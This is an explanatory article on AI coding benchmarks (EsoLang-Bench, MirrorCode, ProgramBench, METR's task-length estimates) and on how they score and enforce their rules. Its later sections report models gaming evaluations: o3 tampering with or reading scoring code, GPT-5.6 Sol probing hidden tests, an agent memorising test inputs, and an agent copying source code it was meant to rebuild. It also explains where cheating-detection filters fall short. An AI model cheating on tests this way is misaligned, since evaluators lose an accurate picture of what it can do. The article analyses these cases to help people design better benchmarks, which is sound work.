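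Weaker agents might fail because they never think of generating the code, or because they can't write a generator that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three weaker agents written advice based on Opus 4.6's session. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate decimal digits, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In another condition, the agents also got a small library of Python code, which contained no solutions to the problems.

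| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Knowing the strategy helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini very little without working code. Agents given only the advice usually tried to follow it, but their generators produced faulty programs. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the library either.

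The Brainfuck library, though, had functions for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which were the difficult part of almost any problem involving numbers. With these functions, Sonnet 4.6's task was more like a Python exercise with an unfamiliar library.

The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The code provided for that language was only a simulator, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs. Perhaps they learned from the simulator's code exactly what each command does, which the reference card in their instructions described less precisely. If so, they had lacked a clear description of the language at least as much as they had lacked tools.

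When Sharma and colleagues allowed more than three test runs per problem, Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages and Sonnet 4.6 solved more in Befunge-98, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom however many runs it had. Opus 4.6 outperformed Sonnet 4.6 with fewer tokens. It found a reusable approach earlier, which reduced the tokens it needed for later problems.

### Poor reasoning, missing tools or difficult languages?

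At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems and no Whitespace problems in the first version of EsoLang-Bench. In the follow-up, at the same setting, it solved 79 Brainfuck problems and all 80 Whitespace problems. It is unlikely to have trained on these problems in between, because OpenAI released it in the same month that the benchmark first appeared. The model must already have been able to work out the solutions, but it couldn't write them down reliably in the required form. For GPT-5.4, this makes it very hard to maintain the first version's claim that the low scores were evidence of models writing code from memory instead of through "genuine programming reasoning".

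The programming language Whitespace is the clearest case. The strong agents began by writing a short program that turned readable commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks. They had similar documentation to the models that never produced a valid program. So the models could learn the language from a description, but had trouble writing invisible text directly.

Missing tools therefore explain much of the gap for the best models, but explain it poorly for the others. Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the same command line and unlimited tests as GPT-5.4, but each solved only four Brainfuck problems. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* website, the agents in the first version also had tools and reached at most 13.8% in any language. Building and debugging a generator is a skill, and it seems reasonable to call part of that skill reasoning.

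It also involves a good deal of recall. For years, hobbyists have written programs that generate Brainfuck, and some are public. Opus 4.6's training data may include a few. As with the rule for 1/3, the unusual constraint may have led the agent to a less common method, which it still had to adapt and debug.

The remaining possibility is that these languages are hard for anyone. Brainfuck's inventor gave it very few commands, and few professional programmers could add two signed numbers in it without much trial and error. Sharma and Chopra didn't test people, but one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and the software that runs the programs. This shows that a person can do it, but not how long it takes or how well that person would do with five attempts.

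Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain the low scores, since AI has won medals at mathematical olympiads and solved open research problems. But the objection is about the languages, and those achievements only show that models can solve hard problems in notation that suits them. Even a good mathematician would find it tedious to multiply two large Roman numerals. Sharma and Chopra also point out that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. But Rust is more common than Brainfuck, and it is also more convenient because it has variables, functions and ordinary numbers.

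The paper's own figures are also hard to explain mainly by a scarcity of public code. Befunge-98 has fewer public repositories than Whitespace, yet when models wrote the code directly, Befunge-98 had the highest scores of the five languages and Whitespace the lowest. With agents, Whitespace became the easiest of the four languages tested, and Brainfuck, by far the most common, was the hardest for most of them. How hard it is in practice to write a correct program with the available tools seems to predict the scores better than the amount of public code does.

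### Inventing a language

Both papers suggest the same remedy, which is to create a new programming language. Sharma and Chopra propose a small artificial language whose syntax is as complex as that of an existing one, with models that have seen different amounts of it in training. Researchers could then vary familiarity and difficulty separately:

| | The model has seen plenty of code in it | The model has seen none |
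|---|---|---|
| Convenient language | Python | An invented language with variables, functions and ordinary numbers |
| Awkward language | An invented language with eight commands, after training on many programs | The same language, without that training |

If unfamiliarity is the main problem, scores should be low in the right-hand column, even for the convenient language. If awkwardness is the main problem, they should be low in the bottom row, even after training. The bottom left cell would be expensive to test because researchers would have to train the model themselves, and they could probably train only a fairly small one.

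The convenient invented language would need different rules for how programs run, as well as different keywords. If only the keywords differed from Python's, an agent could write its program in Python and replace the keywords at the end. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Sharma and Chopra describe, used languages derived from Python. In one of them, Pyth, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in EsoLang-Bench, presumably because the models could draw on what they knew about Python.

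Even then, an agent with a command line could write a translator from Python, as Opus 4.6 effectively did for Brainfuck. A test of whether a model can think in an unfamiliar notation would therefore have to forbid code generators. Sharma and colleagues are more interested in companies' private languages and configuration formats, where an employer would probably be happy with a working translator.

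## Can an agent rebuild a program it can run but not read?

An agent can often rebuild a program without reading its code if the program is fairly small and the agent has example tests and plenty of time. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the MirrorCode benchmark, with perfect copies in 56% of cases. A month earlier, it had produced no perfect copies of the 200 programs in a similar benchmark, ProgramBench. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two benchmarks are designed.

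### A hidden function with a manual

In both benchmarks, the agent gets a program it can run on any input, along with the program's documentation. It can't read the source code or use the internet. It has to write its own version, and automated tests then check whether the copy behaves like the original. The task therefore combines a hidden function with constrained reimplementation.

The manual rules out most hypotheses but leaves many details open. Suppose the manual for a small word counter says only that it prints the *N* most common words in a text. The agent doesn't know whether capitals matter, so it tries "Fig fig". If the program prints "fig 2", it ignores capitals. To find out how the program orders equally common words, the agent can try "pear apricot fig". The program would print apricot, fig, pear if the order is alphabetical, pear, apricot, fig if it follows the order of appearance,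 and fig, pear, apricot if it puts the shortest first. The agent should also ask for −1 words and copy any error message that appears.

A real program has thousands of such details, and some of them are bugs. If the word counter treats "don't" as two words, the copy has to do so as well, because a copy that fixed the bug would fail the test.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR. MirrorCode's 25 target programs include Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests. The agent's copy passes a test only if it prints exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages, and it must pass every test to count as a solution.

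The agent can see most of the tests and has a tool that runs its latest code against them. Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing every input with its expected output. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a copy that secretly calls it won't work.

The designers also choose the programming language. There are six, including Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much less common.

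The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that, in the June paper, Opus 4.7 scored 56%, GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. The unsuccessful copies typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

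The best-known result comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Under the benchmark's rule they still count as failures, because they failed one test of an obscure command for editing dates, an error few users would notice.

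Epoch AI gives agents far more time and money than most benchmarks do. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, evidently without success. *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) summarises preliminary results from April, in which agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought that Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, an entire programming language, with a bigger budget.

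The public leaderboard uses different settings from the June paper. It includes only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages, generally Go and Ada. Epoch AI runs each of these 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The paper covered all 25 programs, allowed 1 billion tokens except on the large ones, and set no time limit. A model could easily score lower on the leaderboard than in the paper, because the leaderboard omits the small programs, which every model can rebuild, but the larger token budget may help it with the medium ones. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

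### ProgramBench

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) automated most of the work of building *ProgramBench* so that it would have enough programs to compare models statistically. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled open-source projects from GitHub, removed the source code and wrote the tests. The 200 programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. They include the database SQLite, the interpreter for the PHP language, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

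The agent that writes the tests can read the source code. It runs the original program on some input and turns the result into a test. It tracks which lines its tests have reached and writes more tests to reach the others. In a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The researchers discard any test that the original doesn't pass consistently or that a dummy program can pass. This leaves a median of 770 tests per program.

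The solver sees none of these tests. It can write in any language and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours. None of the nine models fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs (3%). Six of the models didn't reach 95% on any program.

GPT-5.4 typically explored the original program first, then wrote nearly all of its code at once. In 39.5% of its runs, it never edited an existing file. The Claude models instead kept switching between running the original and writing code.

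Lieret (2026) announced the first full solution on 12 May, less than a week after the paper's date. GPT-5.5 had rebuilt cmatrix, a terminal animation, at two reasoning settings, writing in C at one and in Python at the other. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang calls cmatrix one of the easiest programs. He guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half.

### Why did the same model score 56% and 0%?

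| | MirrorCode, June paper | ProgramBench, May paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| What a test checks | Exactly the same printed text | Often part of the output, or a file the program creates |
| Language | Assigned | The agent's choice |
| Limits | 1 billion tokens except on large programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
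| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Fully solved by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Two of these differences should make MirrorCode harder. Its tests require identical output text, whereas one ProgramBench test for the database DuckDB checks only that the output includes "Bob" and not "Alice". ProgramBench also lets the agent choose the programming language it works best in.

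Program size explains only part of the difference between the MirrorCode and ProgramBench results. FFmpeg, in ProgramBench, is far larger than any program Opus 4.7 rebuilt in MirrorCode. But gotree, which Opus 4.7 rebuilt, has almost twice as many lines as the median ProgramBench program, and no model solved even the ProgramBench programs with a few hundred lines.

The budgets differ greatly, and at the pace of its MirrorCode run, Opus 4.7 could not have finished gotree in six hours. But in 98.1% of ProgramBench's 1,800 runs, the agent chose to submit its program before running out of time, and every one of those programs failed at least one test. A higher limit alone would probably not have helped much when agents already thought they had finished.

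The visible tests are probably the most important difference. They show the agent which features matter, and a failed test shows it that it still has work to do. An agent in ProgramBench has to think of every case itself, and its own tests won't cover behaviour it hasn't noticed. Researchers could check this explanation fairly easily by showing the agents two-thirds of ProgramBench's tests and scoring them on the rest.

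MirrorCode's developers also chose their programs differently. According to Yang and colleagues, the developers began with four hand-vetted programs because these seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar constraints. They wanted programs whose behaviour and documentation were close to a specification, so that the task would not become a reverse-engineering puzzle.

Vetting 200 programs this way is hard, and Yang and colleagues also object to it in principle. They treat the original program as the complete specification, because people disagree about which details are meaningful. For example, the eighth decimal place of a result rarely matters, but it might in a program that calculates a satellite's path. They did look for tests that depended on rounding or similar accidents of implementation. They inspected five programs they had identified as at risk, including a calculator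 and a library for map projections, and found no such tests.

### Undocumented features

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a blog post, argues that some of ProgramBench's tests cover behaviour that a solver can't reasonably be expected to find. Its example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The tests cover two seqtk subcommands that the solver's documentation doesn't mention. One finds runs of a repeated letter, and the other, `kfreq`, deals with how often short sequences occur.

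ProgramBench produces such tests because the agent that writes them can read the source code and tries to reach every line, so it will look for features that someone without the source code may not know about. For the solver, an unlisted subcommand is much like the secret string that makes a hidden function almost impossible to identify. If each attempt took five milliseconds, a script using the solver's 20 processors could try all the nearly 12 million five-letter names in about 50 minutes. But the solver has no reason to think there is anything to find, and this sort of search has little to do with software engineering.

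Yang and colleagues anticipated the objection in their paper, replying that the solver can run the original program, so it can discover any behaviour the tests check by giving the same command. In their view, a solver that never tries that command has explored badly, and exploration is part of what they want to measure. In the interview, Yang calls ProgramBench a test of curiosity and says that engineering skill doesn't help a model that hasn't probed enough.

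This is a good reply when a test uses an odd combination of documented options, but it doesn't work for a subcommand that the solver has no sign of. The paper concedes that such a test would penalise models for missing something they could never observe, and that it might encourage them to try inputs at random.

The researchers also reply that this doesn't happen in practice. They say they audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented options or subcommands. The seqtk example contradicts this, so the audit missed at least one case and may have missed others.

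Undocumented features can make a perfect score practically impossible, but they are unlikely to explain most of the failures. A solver can fail 38 of 770 tests and still reach 95%, yet Opus 4.7 reached 95% on only six programs. Unless undocumented features account for more than 5% of the tests in most of the programs, the models must also have got a lot of documented behaviour wrong.

The blog post suggests letting the agent see some of the tests, as MirrorCode does, or checking whether other software that relies on the program still works with the copy. The second approach would focus the tests on features people use. An undocumented subcommand would then matter only if another program called it.

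### Could the models remember the originals?

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, whose code the models have very likely seen in training. A model that had read seqtk's source code might already know about `kfreq`, so it could pass tests of undocumented features from memory. The same applies to any other detail it would otherwise have to query the program to discover.

Models can also recognise the programs. In an early ProgramBench trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project that one program came from and copied its source code from GitHub. The instructions now tell the agent to work only from what it observes, even if it recognises the program. Blocking internet access prevents this copying, but a model can't ignore what it learned about the program in training.

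Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's authors, argues that the models can't have memorised the answers because the first scores were close to zero. Those scores are good evidence that the models could not write out whole programs from memory. They are little evidence about whether partial memory helped, because a model that remembered half of a program and got the rest wrong would also score zero. The argument doesn't apply to MirrorCode, where the scores are much higher.

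Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs for evidence that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild others that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI infers that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out a contribution. It expects the abilities MirrorCode measures to carry over to code the models haven't seen.

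The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. They suggest that a model can rebuild a program even when the screen detects no memory of it. The failures show only that remembering a program isn't enough to rebuild it. Famous programs probably appear more often in training data and tend to be large, so the models may have failed on them because of their size, even if memory helped. Comparing programs of similar size and difficulty that did and didn't pass the screen would be more informative.

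A screen for remembered text also can't detect everything useful a model may know about a program. One of ProgramBench's targets, the compression tool zstd, replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier ones, then packs the result into a compact code. A programmer with only the tool and its manual would find it extremely hard to work out that code from compressed files. A model that has read a description of the format can skip this step, even if it can't recite a line of zstd's source code. Meeus and colleagues found that models can reproduce what a function does in quite different words, which raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

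Yang and colleagues also had the models write each program in a different language from the original, which should make remembered code less useful, but the results don't show whether the models relied on memory. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The two Opus models may have relied on remembered code, or they may just have lost the language best suited to the task. The GPT models may also have remembered the originals, because they could have carried a remembered design over to the new language.

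The structure of the programs gives better evidence against close copying. The ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The models also wrote far fewer functions.

Later work found a similar difference in agents that divide a job among themselves. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares GPT-6.1 Sol's versions of delta, a ProgramBench target. A single agent put 89% of its code in one file. A version written by several agents had files arranged in layers, with almost no circular dependencies, whereas most files in the original delta belong to one large dependency cycle.

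So these models didn't reproduce the original layout, but layout is among the easiest parts of a design to change. A model can still reuse a memorized algorithm, file format or way of handling an edge case while putting all the code in one long file.

A more direct test would alter the programs, as Schaeffer and Räuker altered a coding task to contradict a remembered rule. A researcher could change some of gotree's rules, such as how a command treats branches of equal length, update the manual and tests to match, and see whether the agent kept following the old rules. Epoch AI has released 22 of the 25 targets, so other researchers could try this.

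## How should such tasks be scored, and their rules enforced?

Changing the scoring rule can alter a result more than changing the model. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured by the time they take a person, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Even without cheating, scores can mislead because of how designers select and compare results.

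### Keeping the best of several submissions

Suppose a program has a true accuracy of 60%, which is what it would score on an endless supply of test examples. On 500 examples its score will vary by luck, and the typical size of this variation, the *standard error*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} = 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Now suppose a model submits five programs that are all this good, and the designer scores each on its own 500 examples. One might get 58% and another 63%. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so a designer who keeps the best one should expect to report about 62.5%. None of the programs is that good.

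WeirdML keeps the best of five submissions but scores them all on the same test set, which usually makes the bias smaller. If the test set happens to be easy, all five scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds nothing to that. Only the examples on which the programs disagree can separate them. If any two of the programs disagree on a fraction *d* of the *n* examples, the expected bias is roughly

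$$1.16\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

If the programs disagree on 10% of 500 examples, the bias is about 1.2 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 48% of the examples, and the bias is again 2.5 points.

A second held-out set removes the bias. The designer uses the first set to choose a program and reports that program's score on the second, which luck on the first set doesn't affect. If the five programs differ in quality, the benefit of choosing a good one remains. The drawback is that splitting the 500 examples in half raises the standard error to 3.1 points.

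Luck can also cause a failed attempt to be scored as a success. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asked agents to improve on 48 published machine-learning results, starting from the original researchers' code. A run succeeds if it beats the published figure by any amount. Training usually involves randomness, so an agent that only retrained the original model a few times might beat the figure without improving anything. Designers can guard against this by requiring a margin larger than the usual difference in results when the same model is trained twice.

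The number of attempts also affects the score. Moukpe and colleagues gave GPT-5 either four runs of six hours or two runs of twelve hours on each task. With their own harness, 33.9% of the shorter runs succeeded, compared with 49.0% of the longer ones. But GPT-5 solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once with four short runs and 56.2% with two long ones. The success rate per run is more useful to somebody who can run the model only once. The share of tasks solved may matter more if they can easily check several answers and keep one that works.

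### Requiring every test to pass

If a program is right on each of 2,001 tests with a probability of 99.9%, and its mistakes are independent, it passes all of them with probability

$$0.999^{2001} \approx 0.135$$

An all-or-nothing rule rejects a program more than 86% of the time even if it fails only two of 2,001 tests on average. Under this rule, the best copies of gotree, which failed one test out of 2,001, count the same as copies that do nothing. The result also depends on how many tests the designer writes. With 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, the same program would pass them all 46% of the time.

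Real mistakes are rarely independent, because one bug tends to break many tests. If each bug broke 20 tests and programs failed two tests on average, only about one program in ten would have a bug, and the other 90% or so would pass every test. The 13.5% figure therefore illustrates how harsh the rule can be and is not a prediction.

Partial credit can be too generous. A compression tool that packs files but can't unpack them is useless, but it might pass half its tests. Yang and colleagues warn that the percentage of tests passed doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works, and that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so they treat full solutions as the main result. Another option is to apply the all-or-nothing rule to each feature separately. A copy of gotree with one faulty command out of more than 40 would then score about 98%.

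Sliding scales can also favour some tasks over others. DeltaML-Bench measures improvement as a percentage of the published figure. One of its tasks has a published accuracy of 93.94%, so even a perfect model would improve on it by only 6.5%. Another has a published error of 0.39, and halving that counts as a 50% improvement. This probably helps explain why the five highest-scoring tasks supplied between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model and set-up. Measuring the share of the remaining error that the agent removed would treat the two tasks more equally.

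### How much can 20 tasks show?

Many of these benchmarks are small. BBQ-Bench has 20 functions and WeirdML has 17 tasks. If a model solves 18 of 20 tasks, its score is 90%, but a somewhat worse or better model could easily have got the same result. The simplest textbook formula puts the true rate between 77% and 103%, which can't be right. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem by asking which true success rates would make the observed result unsurprising. For an observed rate *p̂* on *n* tasks, it is

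$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20, this gives roughly 70–97%. A model that solved 15 would have an interval of 53–89%, so the two overlap a good deal. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to 85–93%.

Comparing two models task by task can help, because both face the same tasks. Suppose one model solved every task the other did and three more. Only those three tasks distinguish them. If the models were equally good, the same model would come out ahead on all three a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that one is better.

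Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks. On BBQ-Bench, for example, Gemini 3 Pro made four attempts at each of 20 functions and scored 92.5%. Treating these 80 attempts as if each were on a different function would give a confidence interval of 85–97%, which is probably too narrow because a model that finds a function once will often find it again.

A large benchmark can have the same problem if only a few of its tasks matter for the comparison. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Frontier progress in 2025 was on tasks lasting between one and four hours, and only 14 of the benchmark's tasks had estimated lengths in that range. A model that was unusually good or bad at a few of them could look much further ahead or behind than it was.

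### Choosing a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the score people get on the same tasks, or the time they need. It depends on who the people are, how long they have and which tools they can use. For example, a specialist in computer vision might see at once how to make new puzzles out of WeirdML's shuffled photographs, while a good programmer from another field might need a day, though neither would make much progress in 20 minutes.

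AI tools make comparing models with humans particularly awkward. In the discussion of *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle points out that people allowed to improve on a language model's solution would always score at least as well as the best model. Banning AI avoids this, but fewer and fewer programmers work without it. He thinks the right choice depends on what the human baseline should represent. He also rules himself out as a test subject because he has read many of the models' solutions and knows what works.

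Designers often estimate human times because measuring them is expensive. Epoch AI estimated that gotree would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, so Claude Opus 4.7 may have been anywhere from 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer working 40 hours a week. Measured times can also mislead. If four of ten people finish a task in an average of five hours and the other six give up after eight, reporting "five hours" leaves out the six, who would have needed more than eight hours or never finished.

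DeltaML-Bench uses published results as its baseline. Before including a task, the designers had people spend 15 to 20 minutes checking that they could get the code running. This shows that an agent has usable code to start from, but nobody knows how often a researcher would beat the published result in six hours.

People may also have a reason to cheat. METR's human testers earn more for higher scores, according to its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR knew of only one case in which a person did something similar to the models' exploits, but people occasionally used simpler tricks that aren't available to the models, such as starting their clock late.

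### Five ways to enforce a rule

If the rules forbid division or a ready-made library, the designer needs some way to make sure the solver complies. The usual methods all have gaps:

| Method | What it stops or catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing libraries, files or internet access | Direct use of whatever is gone | Similar functions in permitted libraries, and anything the model remembers |
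| Inspecting the code | Forbidden names and symbols, or answers typed into the program | The same operation under another name |
| Limiting operations at run time | Forbidden operations, however the solver writes them | Work done before the run, or interference with the monitor |
| Scoring in a separate environment | Tampering with the scoring code, or calls to the original program | Violations that leave no trace in the output |
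| Human review | Tricks that nobody anticipated | Subtle cases, and most runs if there are thousands |

Removing the means to cheat is usually the most dependable way to enforce a rule because it doesn't rely on the solver's cooperation. In a ProgramBench experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating in 20–36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly because the agents had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the researchers couldn't rely on detection either and blocked the internet instead.

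Inspecting code is easy but imprecise. A search for the division sign won't find a call to an averaging function, even though that function divides internally. In RE-Bench's restricted architecture task, models often used forbidden operations, and METR says the automatic scorer sometimes missed them and gave the models very high scores. Inspection can also penalize honest work. DeltaML-Bench's checker looks for suspicious words such as "dummy", but "dummy variable" is a standard statistical term.

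A check made while the program runs is better suited to banned operations. The designer can replace division with a function that stops the program, however the solver writes the division. But this covers only what happens during the run, and the agents in *Agentic WeirdML* got around a 120-second limit by training their networks beforehand. A program that runs alongside the timer or the scoring code may also be able to alter them, as o3 did in some of METR's tests.

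MirrorCode guards against such interference by comparing the recorded outputs somewhere the agent's program can't reach. Epoch AI also told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the current set-up. This is a sensible test for any benchmark, although a later model may still find a way to cheat.

Checks on how a solver worked can be a poor fit for novel tasks. On training tasks, DeltaML-Bench checks for a saved model of a certain size and a log in which the error falls over many rounds. An agent that calculated the answer directly, without a training loop, might produce neither. Because the check is designed around the standard method, it could reject the kind of solution that a novelty benchmark is meant to find.

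Human reviewers can recognise such a solution, but they can't read everything, so designers use automatic filters to choose what they see. METR compared two filters on the same runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One picked out unusually high scores, and the other was a language model that read the transcripts. Both filters caught the same two cases of cheating, the language model alone caught two more, and the score filter alone caught one.

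These numbers give a rough idea of how many cases both filters missed. The language model caught two of the three cases that the high scores revealed. If it catches two-thirds of all cases and it found four, there were about six in total, one more than the five METR knew about. The true number could easily be higher, because a case that is hard for one filter to spot is probably hard for the other.

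### How often do models cheat?

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up instead of doing the intended task. In 2025, METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, which implies at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. Some of its programs looked up the answer the scoring code had already calculated, and others changed how the scoring code judged them.

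On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different. METR also searched RE-Bench more thoroughly, reading every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This turned up many failed attempts to cheat that a filter for high scores would have missed, so the more thorough search could explain some of the 43-fold difference.

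A year later, the problem had become serious enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, for example, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
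| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust estimate. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too strict, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again to see whether the model can do the work.

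The harness can matter as much as the model. With a fairly simple harness, Moukpe and colleagues flagged rule violations in 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's twelve-hour runs and 9.4% of GPT-5's. With their own harness, which explores several solutions and can backtrack, they flagged none for either model. They didn't test which part of the harness made the difference. They also didn't measure how often their checks were wrong, so some violations may have gone unnoticed.

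*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by comparing agents' results on visible and held-out tests, rather than by looking for individual tricks. The agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out ones was 43 to 48 points lower. One agent's supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

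Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far, because ordinary bugs can also produce a gap. If each feature works 95% of the time, a test that combines three will pass only about 86% of the time. The gap still shows how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the software. It also suggests that held-out tests should use the program differently from the visible ones, since more tests of the same kind might have missed the problem.

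Choosing the version with the best visible score can make this worse, because that version may just be the one that fits the visible tests most closely. In SpecBench, the search method that always kept the best-scoring version produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex. But for another harness, OpenCode, it produced a smaller gap than a more elaborate search did.

Telling models not to cheat helps only sometimes. METR added various instructions to one task, including a plain request not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports more success with prohibitions that named the exact trick. These almost eliminated the trick in a task about recording sales, but helped less on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The paper also points out that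 designers can't name tricks they haven't thought of.

Telling models to skip anything they can't do can also work. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this in a task where one of the files was empty, the share of runs with a made-up answer fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which made up an answer in 7% of runs.

### When is a clever solution a violation?

Designers have to say what a rule is for, because its wording doesn't always settle whether a program breaks it. Suppose the rules forbid division, and a program calls a permitted function that averages numbers. If the designer wants code for a chip that can't divide, the program breaks the rule. If the designer only wants to see whether the model can do without the standard attention mechanism, the averaging may be harmless.

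WeirdML's time limit raises the same question. A network trained beforehand is acceptable if the 120 seconds are meant to limit the resources needed for scoring, but not if they are meant to test whether a program can learn quickly. Ihle let those results stand, which was fair to the agents, but readers who treat the limit as a test of fast learning should discount them.

A useful check is whether the solution would still work outside the benchmark. A program that finds the answer in the scorer's memory fails this check, unlike a faster way of adding up a list. The check isn't always enough, because a rule may restrict the method. For example, Brainfuck code generated by a Python program works anywhere, but generating it that way would spoil a test of whether the model can write Brainfuck directly.

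Designers can also ask the model whether its plan matches the user's intention. When METR asked o3 this about one of o3's plans, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently claimed that its exploits were what the user wanted, so its answers can't replace a clear rule.

Evaluators can't always tell whether a model meant to cheat. METR left the restricted architecture task out of its count of reward hacking because the models might have forgotten which operations they could use. A program that uses forbidden operations fails to meet the constraint whatever the model intended, so intent matters only if the designer also wants to draw conclusions about the model's honesty. Those conclusions are best reported separately from the score.

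### A checklist for designers

- State the purpose of every rule, with an example of something it allows and something it forbids.
- Choose the best submission on one held-out set and report its score on another.
- Publish partial scores alongside the number of complete solutions.
- Give the number of tasks, the number of runs per task and a confidence interval.
- Say who the human testers were, how long they had, what tools they used and how many gave up.
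- Remove forbidden resources where possible, and keep answers and scoring code out of the solver's reach.
- Tell an agent to cheat before releasing the benchmark, and fix whatever it finds.
- Let the solver report that it can't finish a task.
- Have people read some runs that no filter flagged, to estimate how much the filters miss.
- If a model cheats, close the loophole, run the task again and publish both results.

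## What do the scores predict, and how long do they stay informative?

Scores on novel tasks mostly follow a model's general ability, and it is unclear whether they predict performance on research work any better than a general ability index. Tests can also become too easy for the best models within months. When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves.

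### Do they measure more than general ability?

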